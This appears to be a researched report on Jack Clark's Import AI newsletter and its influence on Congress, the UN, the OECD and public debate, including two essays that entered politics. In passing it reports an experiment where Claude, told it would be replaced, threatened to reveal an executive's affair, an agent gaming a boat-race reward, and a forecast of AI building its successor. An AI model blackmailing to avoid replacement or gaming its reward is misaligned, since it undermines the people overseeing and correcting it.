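# Import AI's influence on policymakers, researchers and public debate about AI

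## What is Import AI, and who reads it?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI). Its author, Jack Clark, summarises new research papers, comments on why they matter and often closes with a short science-fiction story. He started it in August 2016, as he was leaving journalism, and kept writing it while he ran policy at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and then co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Public bodies often mention the newsletter when they introduce Clark, and two of its essays have drawn him into political argument. The extent of its influence on policymakers' decisions, researchers' work and public debate about AI is harder to establish, partly because Clark has also advised governments in person over the same ten years.

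### From technology reporter to AI executive

Clark began as a reporter on computing infrastructure. He freelanced, worked for the news site ZDNet and spent 19 months covering data systems and cloud networks for The Register, a British technology site, before joining Bloomberg in August 2014, as Roush reported in *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (2016). At Bloomberg he first covered firms such as Oracle and Dell, and by 2016 he was covering Google and AI. His editor there, Alistair Barr, recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* (2025) asking him how to get better stories about AI. Clark usually answered "just read the research papers", which is roughly what he does for the newsletter.

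Clark sent out the first issue of *Import AI* on 1 August 2016. The next day he told Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg colleague, that he was giving up journalism because "AI is more important than anything else". Weisenthal read the messages out years later on a podcast (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). In the fourth issue, three weeks after the first, Clark (2016) announced that he had joined OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old, as strategy and communications director. He described the job as "explaining AI to the world", and named journalists, researchers and regulators as his audience. He planned to continue the newsletter in his spare time.

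The newsletter therefore predates Clark's job at OpenAI, and OpenAI did not commission it. But the audience he named for that job was much the same as the newsletter's, and the two audiences have overlapped ever since. He became OpenAI's policy director, left in 2020, helped to found Anthropic in 2021 and ran policy there for about five years. In early March 2026 he gave up that post to lead the Anthropic Institute, according to TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026). The company announced the new unit on 11 March, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), and made Clark its head of public benefit. The institute brings together three research teams. Anthropic describes its goal as telling the world what the company learns while it builds its most advanced systems, which makes explaining AI to outsiders Clark's main job for the first time since 2016.

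### What an issue contains

The first issue was a few hundred words long and had about seven short notes, including one on a technique for generating images, one on gender bias in language software and one on a test of common sense that computers were failing. A decade later, an issue is about two thousand words long and follows a fixed format. Issue 482, from late November 2026, is a good example.

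In *Import AI 482*, Clark covers four pieces of news. Chinese researchers released a benchmark, or standard test, for AI systems that tune software to run faster on Huawei's chips. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a United States government laboratory, tested whether AI systems can judge the reliability of their own experiments. Two Stanford professors raised $110 million for a company that wants many small specialised models to compete with a few giant ones. A Chinese group published 105,263 samples of sensor data to help drones recognise other drones in the air. Each item has a headline, a one-line teaser, a summary with long quotations from the source, a comment headed "Why this matters" and a link to the original.

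The Livermore item is typical of how Clark handles a paper, in that he explains the task and gives the result before offering an opinion. An AI agent receives a sample of an unknown material, a program that simulates how heat moves through it, and the result of one heating experiment. It may design four more experiments, and must then report the material's thermal properties, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In some runs the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, and the agent gets no warning. Clark reports that in those runs, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which is made by Clark's own company, were reliable at their default settings. He reads the paper as a further sign of "an era of AI-driven science". One laboratory exercise can't establish that, but he presents it as one indication among several.

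The comments are probably the most useful part for a reader in government. Few officials would open the paper on Huawei's chips, which is a technical document about low-level software. In his comment, Clark connects it to export controls, the rules that keep the best Western chips out of China. Better software lets Chinese firms get more from the chips they already have. He also says when he is guessing. Writing about the drone data, he supposes that armed forces have far better material from the war in Ukraine, and adds that he is "speculating wildly here".

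The issue closes with "Tech Tales", its regular fiction slot. This story is written as a memoir from 2033. A treaty forbids machines to use anything they invent until people can explain it, so specialists walk through enormous buildings that machines and humans have designed to teach them the new science. By the end, the narrator suspects that the buildings are teaching them to think like machines. Below the story, Clark lists what prompted it, including the year's many AI-written mathematics papers. He thinks people may take far longer to understand these papers than the machines took to produce them.

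Clark sometimes publishes a long essay instead of news. *Import AI 410* included one from his occasional series "Import A-Idea", about people who go into AI policy because they believe that AI could end the world. Other long pieces began as speeches. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) printed a lecture that he had given two days earlier at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. He told the economists, bankers and policymakers there that the "singularity", a period in which AI speeds up science faster than people can easily follow, had already begun. In a note to readers, he wrote that such speeches "draw heavily from the newsletter".

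### The stated aim, and three words for influence

Clark writes on the newsletter's page that the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people. He wants to reduce information asymmetries, where a few people know much more than everyone else. He believes that if this happens, societies "will naturally build the infrastructures necessary to maintain stability".

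The word "naturally" covers three steps. For the newsletter to help in the way Clark hopes, people have to receive it, they have to use what they read, and an institution has to act differently as a result. The newsletter can succeed at one step and fail at the next, so each step needs its own name.

*Reach* is how many people receive or read the newsletter, and who they are. *Uptake* is visible use of the newsletter by others, such as a citation, a quotation, a news story or a public reply. *Effect* is a decision, a rule or a choice of research topic that would have been different without the newsletter.

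If a legislator's aide receives issue 482, that is reach. If the aide copies the point about Huawei's chips into a briefing note and credits Clark, that is uptake. There is an effect only if the legislator then changes a clause in an export control bill and would not have done so had the aide never seen the newsletter. That last condition is very hard to check, because the aide might have found the paper elsewhere or heard the same point from Clark in a meeting, in which case the influence would belong to an Anthropic executive and not to the newsletter. In his note on the IMF speech, Clark is open about holding several positions at once, calling himself "a narrator of what is happening in AI", one of the people making it happen, and a translator between communities.

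### How many people read it

Almost every published figure for the newsletter's reach comes from a short biography of Clark on the website of an organisation that invited or appointed him. The earliest is from April 2018, when the U.S. House of Representatives published a biography for a hearing at which he was a witness. The same figure appears in *Jack Clark*, a profile on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries that sets widely used principles for AI. That profile was written while Clark was OpenAI's policy director. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the same figure on its own *Jack Clark* page, written after he had left OpenAI. A 2022 OECD event page, also titled *Jack Clark*, gives a higher one.

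Clark's *About* page, on his own site, is a biography from recent years. It mentions work that ended in 2024 and still calls him head of policy, so he must have written it between 2024 and March 2026. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, gives the highest figure in any of these biographies. It uses his new title, so it dates from after March 2026.

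| Date of the text | Readership as worded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | "more than ten thousand experts around the world" | U.S. House of Representatives |
| About 2018–20 | "more than ten thousand experts" | OECD, profile |
| About 2021 | "more than ten thousand experts" | CNAS |
| 2022 | "more than 25,000 people around the world" | OECD, event page |
| 2024 to March 2026 | "70,000 people each week" | Clark |
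| After March 2026 | "more than 100,000 people every week" | ITU |

Import AI's stated readership grew tenfold between April 2018 and 2026, or about 32% a year over a little more than eight years. The rate is approximate because both readership figures are minimums, given as "more than" a number. There is no known figure for the newsletter's first twenty months, from August 2016 to April 2018.

The growth between the table's middle rows means very little. It is much more likely that organisations kept copying an old sentence while the list grew than that readership stood still for about three years and then jumped by a factor of two and a half. Organisations also leave old sentences online. In 2026, *Jack Clark*, a page by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, still gave the figure of 25,000.

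The rows also aren't independent measurements, because the numbers probably all come from Clark. Organisers usually print what a speaker sends them, and an Oxford University page for a speaker event, the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, has the same biography as the ITU, word for word. The numbers could still be right, since only Clark can see his mailing list, but no outsider has checked them.

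Public evidence of a subscriber count from Substack, which hosts the email edition, is thin. The *Import AI* page on upcarta, a link-sharing site, preserves a Substack description of uncertain date that mentions "tens of thousands of readers". The only precise number is in Frontier Voices' *Jack Clark*, a profile that puts the list at more than 114,000 subscribers. That would fit the ITU's figure well, but it is weak support because an AI system wrote the profile, which gives no source for the number and says Clark was at Bloomberg from 2015 to 2017, although Roush reported his departure in August 2016.

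The subscriber count does not measure readership, because some subscribers never open the emails and other people read the newsletter without subscribing, either free on the web or through a colleague. Clark has not explained whether "read by" refers to email addresses, opened emails or an estimate that includes visitors to his site.

### Who the readers are

The make-up of Import AI's audience matters more for a study of its influence than the audience's size, but much less is known about it. Clark's biographies called the readers "experts" until about 2021 and "people" after that. A mailing list of 100,000 can hardly consist of specialists, and even "experts" was only a description by Clark or his hosts. Clark has published no breakdown by profession, so 100,000 readers could include a hundred government officials or a thousand. Their seniority matters too, since a hundred well-placed officials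 could have more influence than a thousand junior ones.

Scattered evidence points to researchers, journalists and policy readers. Barr calls Import AI one of the most popular email newsletters on AI and writes that many researchers in the field follow it. He knows Clark well and gives no numbers, so this is an informed but friendly impression. At least one journalist has found a story there. A fragment of a news article from Clark's OpenAI years, which appears among the comments on his site, credits him as the expert who "first flagged the paper" in his newsletter. Another comment comes from an admirer in Washington for a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. This shows that people near the policy world read the newsletter, but one friendly comment doesn't show how many.

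No serving legislator, government official or ministerial adviser appears to have said publicly that they read Import AI. Officials rarely say which newsletters they read, so this is weak evidence that they don't read it. The mentions on the websites of the House, the OECD and the ITU don't show that officials read it either, because staff can copy in a speaker's biography without having read the newsletter.

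## How does the newsletter connect with Clark's work for Congress, the UN, the OECD and the AI Index?

Since 2018 Clark has told legislators and diplomats that governments should measure and test AI themselves, so that they don't have to rely on companies' claims about what it can do. This is similar to the newsletter's stated aim of reducing information asymmetries, but the evidence that his policy advice grew out of the newsletter is weaker than the similarity suggests. In 2018 Clark credited a different project with shaping his view, and his clearest statement that his speeches depend on Import AI dates from October 2026.

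### The case for measurement, 2018 to 2022

Clark testified to Congress at least six times between 2018 and 2025, first for OpenAI and then for Anthropic.

| Date | Committee | Employer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2018 | House Oversight | OpenAI | AI and public policy |
| 13 June 2019 | House Intelligence | OpenAI | Deepfakes |
| 26 June 2019 | House Science | OpenAI | Social and ethical effects of AI |
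| 29 September 2022 | Senate Commerce | Anthropic | New computing technologies |
| 6 February 2024 | House Science | Anthropic | AI in scientific research |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Anthropic | AI competition with China |

Clark's testimony at the first of these hearings, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), listed things about AI that the government had no good way of finding out. Makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. Robotics researchers had no standard environments for comparing their machines. There was little information on how widely companies and public agencies used AI, and little coordinated work on whether it was ready for fields such as healthcare.

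Clark asked for long-term funding for measurement and suggested putting one agency in charge, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and tests. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced more than 700 reports on technology between 1972 and 1995. One of his reasons was that witnesses like him, however well-meaning, could not replace officials who had studied the subject themselves.

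Clark told the committee that this view came from his work on the AI Index, which had "significantly influenced" his thinking about what government should do. The AI Index is a Stanford University project that publishes a yearly report of data on AI, including counts of research papers, patents and job advertisements. Clark worked on it from 2017 to 2024 and became its co-chair. In that work he encountered the gaps in the data that he described to Congress.

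He developed the argument further in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), a paper he wrote with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge. They argue that AI changes faster than ordinary lawmaking can follow, so a government that waits for a scandal before legislating will usually be late. They propose that governments build permanent capacity to track what AI systems can do and what happens when people use them. Officials could then spot a dangerous ability or a harmful product early and base rules on their own evidence. They suggest starting with small pilot projects.

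At the OECD, Clark co-chaired a working group on a more basic problem, which is that governments can't count or regulate AI systems without a common way to describe them. The group's work led to a framework, published in 2022, that describes any system along five dimensions:

- people and planet, meaning whom the system affects and how
- economic context, such as the industry that uses it
- data and input
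- the AI model itself
- task and output, meaning what the system does and produces

Suppose a shop uses a language model to recommend shoes, and a welfare office uses the same model to assess benefit claims. The two systems look identical under "AI model" but very different under "people and planet", so a regulator who looked only at the technology would miss the most important difference.

By the time of the Senate hearing in September 2022, Clark also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022) used the AI Index to show senators what they could learn from measurement. American papers received about 30% of citations at AI conferences in 2021, compared with about 15% for Chinese papers, while China filed 51% of the world's AI patents. Clark asked Congress to fund more monitoring of this kind, shared tests of AI systems,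 and computing power that university researchers could use to examine the largest models.

Clark wanted outside testers because developers often don't know what they have built. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, users discovered that it could do some basic computer programming. "Gender Shades", a study by outside researchers, found that commercial face recognition systems had harmful biases. Clark told the senators that after this study appeared, NIST changed its face recognition test to account for the demographics of the people a system would be used on. This effect is traceable because one can name the study, the agency and the test that changed. No similar link between an issue of Import AI and a specific change has come to light.

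### The UN Security Council, July 2023

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain called the meeting while it held the council's presidency and was preparing to host a summit on AI safety that autumn. Clark and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were the two outside experts who spoke.

According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark opened by saying that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors". He warned that people could misuse AI systems, for instance by using one that understands biology to make weapons. He also warned that the systems were unpredictable, and compared developing them to building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". He added that a very small group of companies controlled the technology, and asked the diplomats to think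 of AI as a kind of labour that anyone can buy at an ever lower price. He told them that a company selling a substitute for human work will gain political power.

Clark's answer to all of this was testing. He pointed out that people in critical jobs go through rigorous evaluation, and asked why AI should be different. There were no agreed standards for testing the most advanced systems, so companies knew more about them than the governments they dealt with. He warned that without investment in testing, the world risked regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. His own company, Anthropic, could pose that danger. The company could also easily accept his request, since he asked for better tests and not for limits on what companies may build.

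The member states thanked him and mostly turned to their own concerns. Switzerland came closest to taking up his point, calling for a framework shared by governments, companies and researchers and saying that Clark had made the need for one "very clear". China's ambassador wanted evaluation throughout an AI system's life and the ability to "press the pause button", but also attacked countries that block others' access to technology. The American representative pointed to voluntary guidelines that NIST had already published.

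Brazil and Russia questioned whether the council should be discussing AI. Brazil's ambassador thought the General Assembly was a better place to discuss it. Russia's representative called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and opposed any international oversight body. The meeting ended without a decision, and nobody mentioned Import AI.

### The 2025 hearing

In June 2025 Clark testified before the House committee that deals with competition from China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, and money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit inside NIST that tests AI models.

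Clark's evidence had changed since 2022, and he now relied heavily on tests that Anthropic had run on its own models and on those of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. When Anthropic's staff put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to DeepSeek's updated R1 model, it refused only four, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. Clark concluded that the government should run such tests itself and keep the questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them. The figures support his point that someone should check AI models. But they came from a competitor of DeepSeek, and some of his other requests, such as letting agencies buy directly from AI laboratories, would have helped Anthropic's sales.

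Members had clearly been following Anthropic's research. In one experiment, the company's staff gave Claude access to a fictional firm's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace Claude and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should be worried (U.S. House of Representatives, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025, transcript). Clark said he shouldn't, because American companies do this research and publish it, but Dunn replied that he was "not sure" he felt much better.

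Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that carry out AI research. Clark called this an opportunity and a challenge, and said nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail designing its own successor. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside testing should be compulsory for high-risk uses. Clark thought it was "too early" because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. When Khanna asked what to do about jobs, Clark recommended collecting more data from AI companies. Khanna asked for other ideas, and Clark repeated that "we have to start with data".

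This exchange shows a weakness in Clark's argument. Measuring a problem before acting on it is hard to object to, but a company can also use that advice to delay rules it would have to obey. Seven years after he first asked Congress to fund measurement, Clark was still telling members that the tests had to come first. In his defence, the systems had changed so much that tests from 2018 would have been useless. He also asked for a federal law based on transparency, and said that states should remain able to act if Congress did not.

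The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Clark a mixed review in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. He thought Clark had said "many very helpful things", and accepted his argument that safety features can make AI more attractive to customers. But he accused Clark of "holding back key information" about how dangerous the technology could become, and thought Anthropic was wrong to see this as good strategy. On Dunn's question, Mowshowitz agreed that companies should publish their findings, but pointed out that publishing them doesn't explain why nobody should worry. He also quoted the analyst Peter Wildeford, who considered the hearing Congress's most serious discussion yet of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Much of the credit for that belongs to others at the hearing. Moran brought up automated research himself, and Mark Beall, a witness from the advocacy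 group AI Policy Network, gave the bluntest warnings about losing control.

Beall also asked Congress for a classified government programme to test AI systems. Clark may have helped bring about the AI testing institute that the United States set up at NIST in late 2023, later renamed CAISI, but he was one of many people making the case. He had proposed in 2018 that NIST measure AI for the government, and his testimony that year named NIST and two defence and intelligence research agencies as already doing related work. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that policies in the European Union, China, the United States and Britain all relied on testing in some form.

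### Where the newsletter comes in

Dunn's question is also the closest any member of Congress has come to publicly saying that he reads Import AI. He introduced the blackmail experiment as coming from "one of your recent newsletters". Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, had earlier presented Clark as the writer of Import AI, "a widely-followed newsletter on AI and geopolitics". If Dunn meant Import AI, this is a clear case of a legislator using an item from the newsletter to question a witness.

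The newsletter may not have been Dunn's source, though. He didn't name it, and he was unsure at first whether the system was ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic had published the experiment itself, and Clark had described it to the committee a few minutes earlier. Wildeford took the question to be about a paper by Anthropic. Members also heard from Clark in person outside the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled a private meeting in which Clark had described giving Claude his diary entries and asking what he had left out. Dunn also seems to have met Clark before, since he greeted him with "good to see you again".

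The written testimonies offer less evidence of a connection. The 2022 testimony is most like an issue of Import AI. Clark cites more than twenty papers, web pages and reports, many of them recent, and explains each in a sentence or two before saying why it matters for policy. He tells senators, for example, that Huawei published its own version of GPT-3 eleven months after OpenAI's paper, which showed how quickly Chinese laboratories could catch up. Reading and summarising papers every week must make such a document easier to write. But finding the same study in a testimony and an earlier issue would show only that Clark had read it, and he would have read many of these papers for the AI Index or Anthropic anyway. By 2025 the most detailed evidence in his testimony came from inside Anthropic, and he didn't mention the newsletter in his written statement.

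The strongest evidence of a link is the IMF lecture of 17 October 2026, one of the speeches that Clark says draw on the newsletter. In his note to readers, he traced the lecture to a trend they had watched him cover all year, the arrival of AI at the frontier of science. He also argued in Bangkok that real scientific discovery is a test of creativity, a subject named in the title of the previous issue.

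The lecture is structured like a series of newsletter items. Clark reported scores on demanding tests, such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the best AI systems had gone from 2% to 94% in about two years. He then described a new physics test on which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems. When its answers differed from the experts', the experts rechecked their work and found that they had been wrong in several cases. Clark then turned to policy, where he wanted countries to build laboratories, robots and data centres, and to keep strict human oversight of AI in biology. He also called for "unusual and serious rules" for the companies that develop AI.

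Clark also printed the lecture in full in the newsletter, and a few weeks later he referred back to it in *Import AI 480* when he reported that an AI system had proved a conjecture about quantum computing. He therefore uses the newsletter both to collect material for his speeches and to share them with people who weren't there.

The press treated the lecture as news about Anthropic. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *Anthropic联合创始人* (2026), led with the company's projection that AI could raise American economic output by nearly half by 2030, to $44 trillion. Clark had presented this as one scenario, in which AI keeps improving and spreads quickly. The news service also reported that his audience was several hundred government and finance officials, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, which gave investors a reason to care about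 the forecast.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) was less enthusiastic, and paired the lecture with a note by IMF staff, who expected the gains to depend on infrastructure and on how widely people adopt AI. An interview-style piece by Bhatt, in *Bangkok*, published in the Mauritian newspaper Le Mauricien, focused on Clark's hope that AI will teach people about themselves. The day before the lecture, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reported his remark that President Trump opposed regulating AI but China did not. All four pieces identified Clark with Anthropic in their headlines or opening lines.

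Clark told the audience in Bangkok that for a decade, which is also the newsletter's lifetime, he had urged governments around the world to build enough electricity and data centre capacity for powerful AI, but that "not many policymakers listened."

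## What happened when essays from the newsletter entered political debate?

Two essays in Import AI started arguments well beyond the newsletter's usual readers. The first, in October 2025, drew an attack from the White House. The second, in May 2026, estimated the probability that AI would soon be able to build its own successor, and researchers and forecasters disputed the estimate.

### The speech about fear, October 2025

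The first essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), began as a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. Clark printed it in issue 431 on 13 October. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. He said that when people turn the light on AI, they find a "real and mysterious creature", and that some people are spending a great deal of money to persuade them it is just a tool.

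Clark's main argument was that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the right starting conditions, add data and computing power, then run tests to find out what they have made. Clark said that each larger system is better at useful work and also seems more aware of what it is. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, showed a jump in this "situational awareness". Clark did not claim that the model was conscious. He said his policy views didn't depend on that question, because the behaviour was a sign of something complicated that nobody could fully explain or predict.

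He also described an experiment from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at OpenAI. They were training an AI agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score. The boat drove in circles instead of finishing the race, crashing into walls and catching fire, because hitting the same targets repeatedly earned more points. Clark thought that training a language model to be helpful had the same problem, since it also relies on a score that only roughly matches what people want.

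In the short policy section, Clark wanted AI companies to spend more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and he wanted the public to make demands. He said people worried about jobs should "force us to share economic data". Those worried about children or mental health should force companies to monitor their platforms for harm, and those worried about AI systems with the wrong goals should force companies to publish what they know. He expected a crisis at some point and wanted disclosure rules in place before then.

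### The charge of regulatory capture

Clark also shared the essay on X. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was quoting Clark's post on X, as Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, so he may not have read the newsletter itself.

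The argument behind such a charge is that rich companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and start-ups often can't, so a rich company gains by frightening governments into regulating. A suspicious reader could find some support for this in the speech, where Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Clark had warned the UN Security Council about regulatory capture in 2023.

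But the speech mentions no state or bill. The "frenzy" was an older quarrel, which Axios' *New AI battle* traced to that year's budget negotiations. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt". After it failed to become law, the company endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large AI developers to be more open about their work and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September, about two weeks before Clark's essay appeared.

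Clark told Bloomberg the attack was "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed the California law only because Congress had made no progress on a national one. He wanted simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups, and compared them to labels on food and medicine. If the rules exempt small companies, the charge of regulatory capture is much weaker, although large rivals could still object that Anthropic was asking for rules it already found easy to follow.

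Others then joined in, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his investment firm, Greylock, owned a stake in it. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, endorsed Sacks in one word.

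Within eight days, debate over Clark's speech about the strangeness of AI had become an argument about whether Anthropic was loyal to the administration. On 21 October, Amodei published a long statement about "inaccurate claims" regarding Anthropic's policies. He said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise harmful ones. He didn't defend Clark's image of a creature in the dark.

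### Sincere, but still self-interested?

Reed Albergotti (2025), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, considered Clark and Amodei's motives in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged that they "aren't faking it". He thought the two sides held different views of the technology. Sacks saw gradual improvement and healthy competition, while Clark, who works near some of the best researchers, thought AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. Albergotti also quoted the essay's lines about growing systems that nobody fully understands.

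Clark can be honestly afraid and still work for a company that profits from the rules he recommends, so defending his sincerity answers only half of Sacks's charge. Safety advocates have made a different objection. Albergotti cited a debate about Anthropic between Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, and Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff are worried, but said that by building AI anyway they make it "okay for anybody to build AI". Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but would have preferred that nobody was moving towards AI far more capable than people.

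This objection is harder for Clark to answer than Sacks's. In the speech, he said he was "deeply afraid" and felt responsible for Anthropic's part in AI development, but he did not explain why someone who fears the technology should help build it. Anthropic's usual answer is that someone will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders. That argument depends on whether Anthropic makes its competitors more careful or only faster.

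No one has identified a law that the exchange changed. SB 53 had already passed and the moratorium had already failed. The White House kept trying to override state laws. In June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, it was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn over a package that would do so in return for protections for children and against deepfakes. The quarrel also did not immediately shut Anthropic out of government. Sacks, who denied targeting the company, pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

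Import AI played a small part in the episode by giving the speech a permanent text that people could link to and quote. X brought the essay to Sacks's attention, or at least gave him something to answer, and Clark's job made it worth answering because it gave Sacks a company to accuse.

### The forecast, May 2026

In the October speech, Clark said that AI was beginning to improve "bits of the next AI". Seven months later, on 4 May, he devoted issue 455 to the idea. In that issue, *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated a chance of at least 60% that an AI system would be able to build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. He put the chance at 30% for 2027.

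He assembled the case from public test results, many of which he had already written about, and referred back to eight earlier issues. It has three main parts:

- **AI can write software.** On SWE-Bench, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in existing programs, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.
- **AI can work alone for longer.** METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In 2022, the best system could complete 30-second tasks about half the time. By 2026 it could do this with 12-hour tasks.
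- **AI can do parts of AI research.** On PostTrainBench, AI agents try to improve small language models by training them further. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions of the same models that human experts had trained.

To argue that these separate skills could add up to a complete researcher, Clark said that most progress in AI comes from routine engineering, where people make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. If AI can do that work, he argued, it can push itself forward even without brilliant ideas. He admitted that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. His examples of its creativity were modest. In one, a team used Google's Gemini on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting.

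The 60% is Clark's judgment of how much creativity AI research needs and how soon AI will have it, not a figure calculated from the test scores. He said that if the forecast fails, he will conclude that today's approach to AI has a "fundamental deficiency" that people will have to fix.

The essay also warned about safety. If a method for keeping AI systems honest is 99.9% accurate and each system trains the next, accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, so it shows how small faults could build up but doesn't predict how many would.

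### How the forecast spread

Clark's new position helped the essay spread. On Thursday of the same week, the Anthropic Institute published its research agenda, which it had first shown to Axios. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* combined the agenda, an interview with Clark and his 60% forecast in one story, which didn't mention Import AI. In the five-page agenda, the institute warned of a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems suddenly start improving extremely fast, and proposed a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would respond. Axios called this a sign that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but also "a positioning play" by a company whose brand is built on responsibility.

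In the agenda, the institute Clark leads promised monthly reports on how AI is changing work. Clark had told the public in October to demand similar economic data, but Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily.

Some coverage started from the newsletter. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) named Import AI in its first paragraph and went through the test results one by one. The little-known blog post *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* is a rare account by a reader of how the essay affected his thinking. He had long believed that AI might never improve itself recursively, but wrote that the "gut punch Jack Clark delivered" had made him revisit his assumptions.

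People who follow AI policy already knew the subject. In February, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* had argued that the leading American laboratories were automating much of their research. Clark added a date and a probability, and his position as a co-founder of one of those laboratories made the estimate newsworthy. In August, TIME called the forecast his first major act at the institute, again without naming the newsletter. He told the magazine that he wanted to alert policymakers to the evidence and the risks so that they might consider less familiar policies.

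A month after the essay, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published a longer version, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), with figures from inside the company. They reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its software. They also repeated much of the newsletter's argument, including its quotation from Thomas Edison about inspiration and perspiration.

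Fortune (2026) called the report viral and wrote that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development while preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics could therefore suspect the company of exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules, or of exaggerating its progress to attract investors.

### What the critics said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave the bluntest reply. He told Clark, "Then you'll die with the rest of us", according to MindStudio's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark*, a blog post by a company that sells AI tools. The quotation is second-hand, and MindStudio describes the eight-word sentence as "four words", so the wording may not be exact. Yudkowsky also compared the problem to the type of nuclear reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, where a design flaw led to disaster under unusual conditions.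 He objected to the idea that people could control what came next, not to the 60%.

Other critics thought the number was too high. The Decoder quoted the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who expected AI to take over the work of junior researchers but not "research taste and creativity", such as planning a long series of experiments to fill a gap in the field. The essay *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* argued against the forecast in detail and put the chance below 10%. It accepted that AI was speeding up research, but argued that Clark had confused automating many parts of research with running the whole process.

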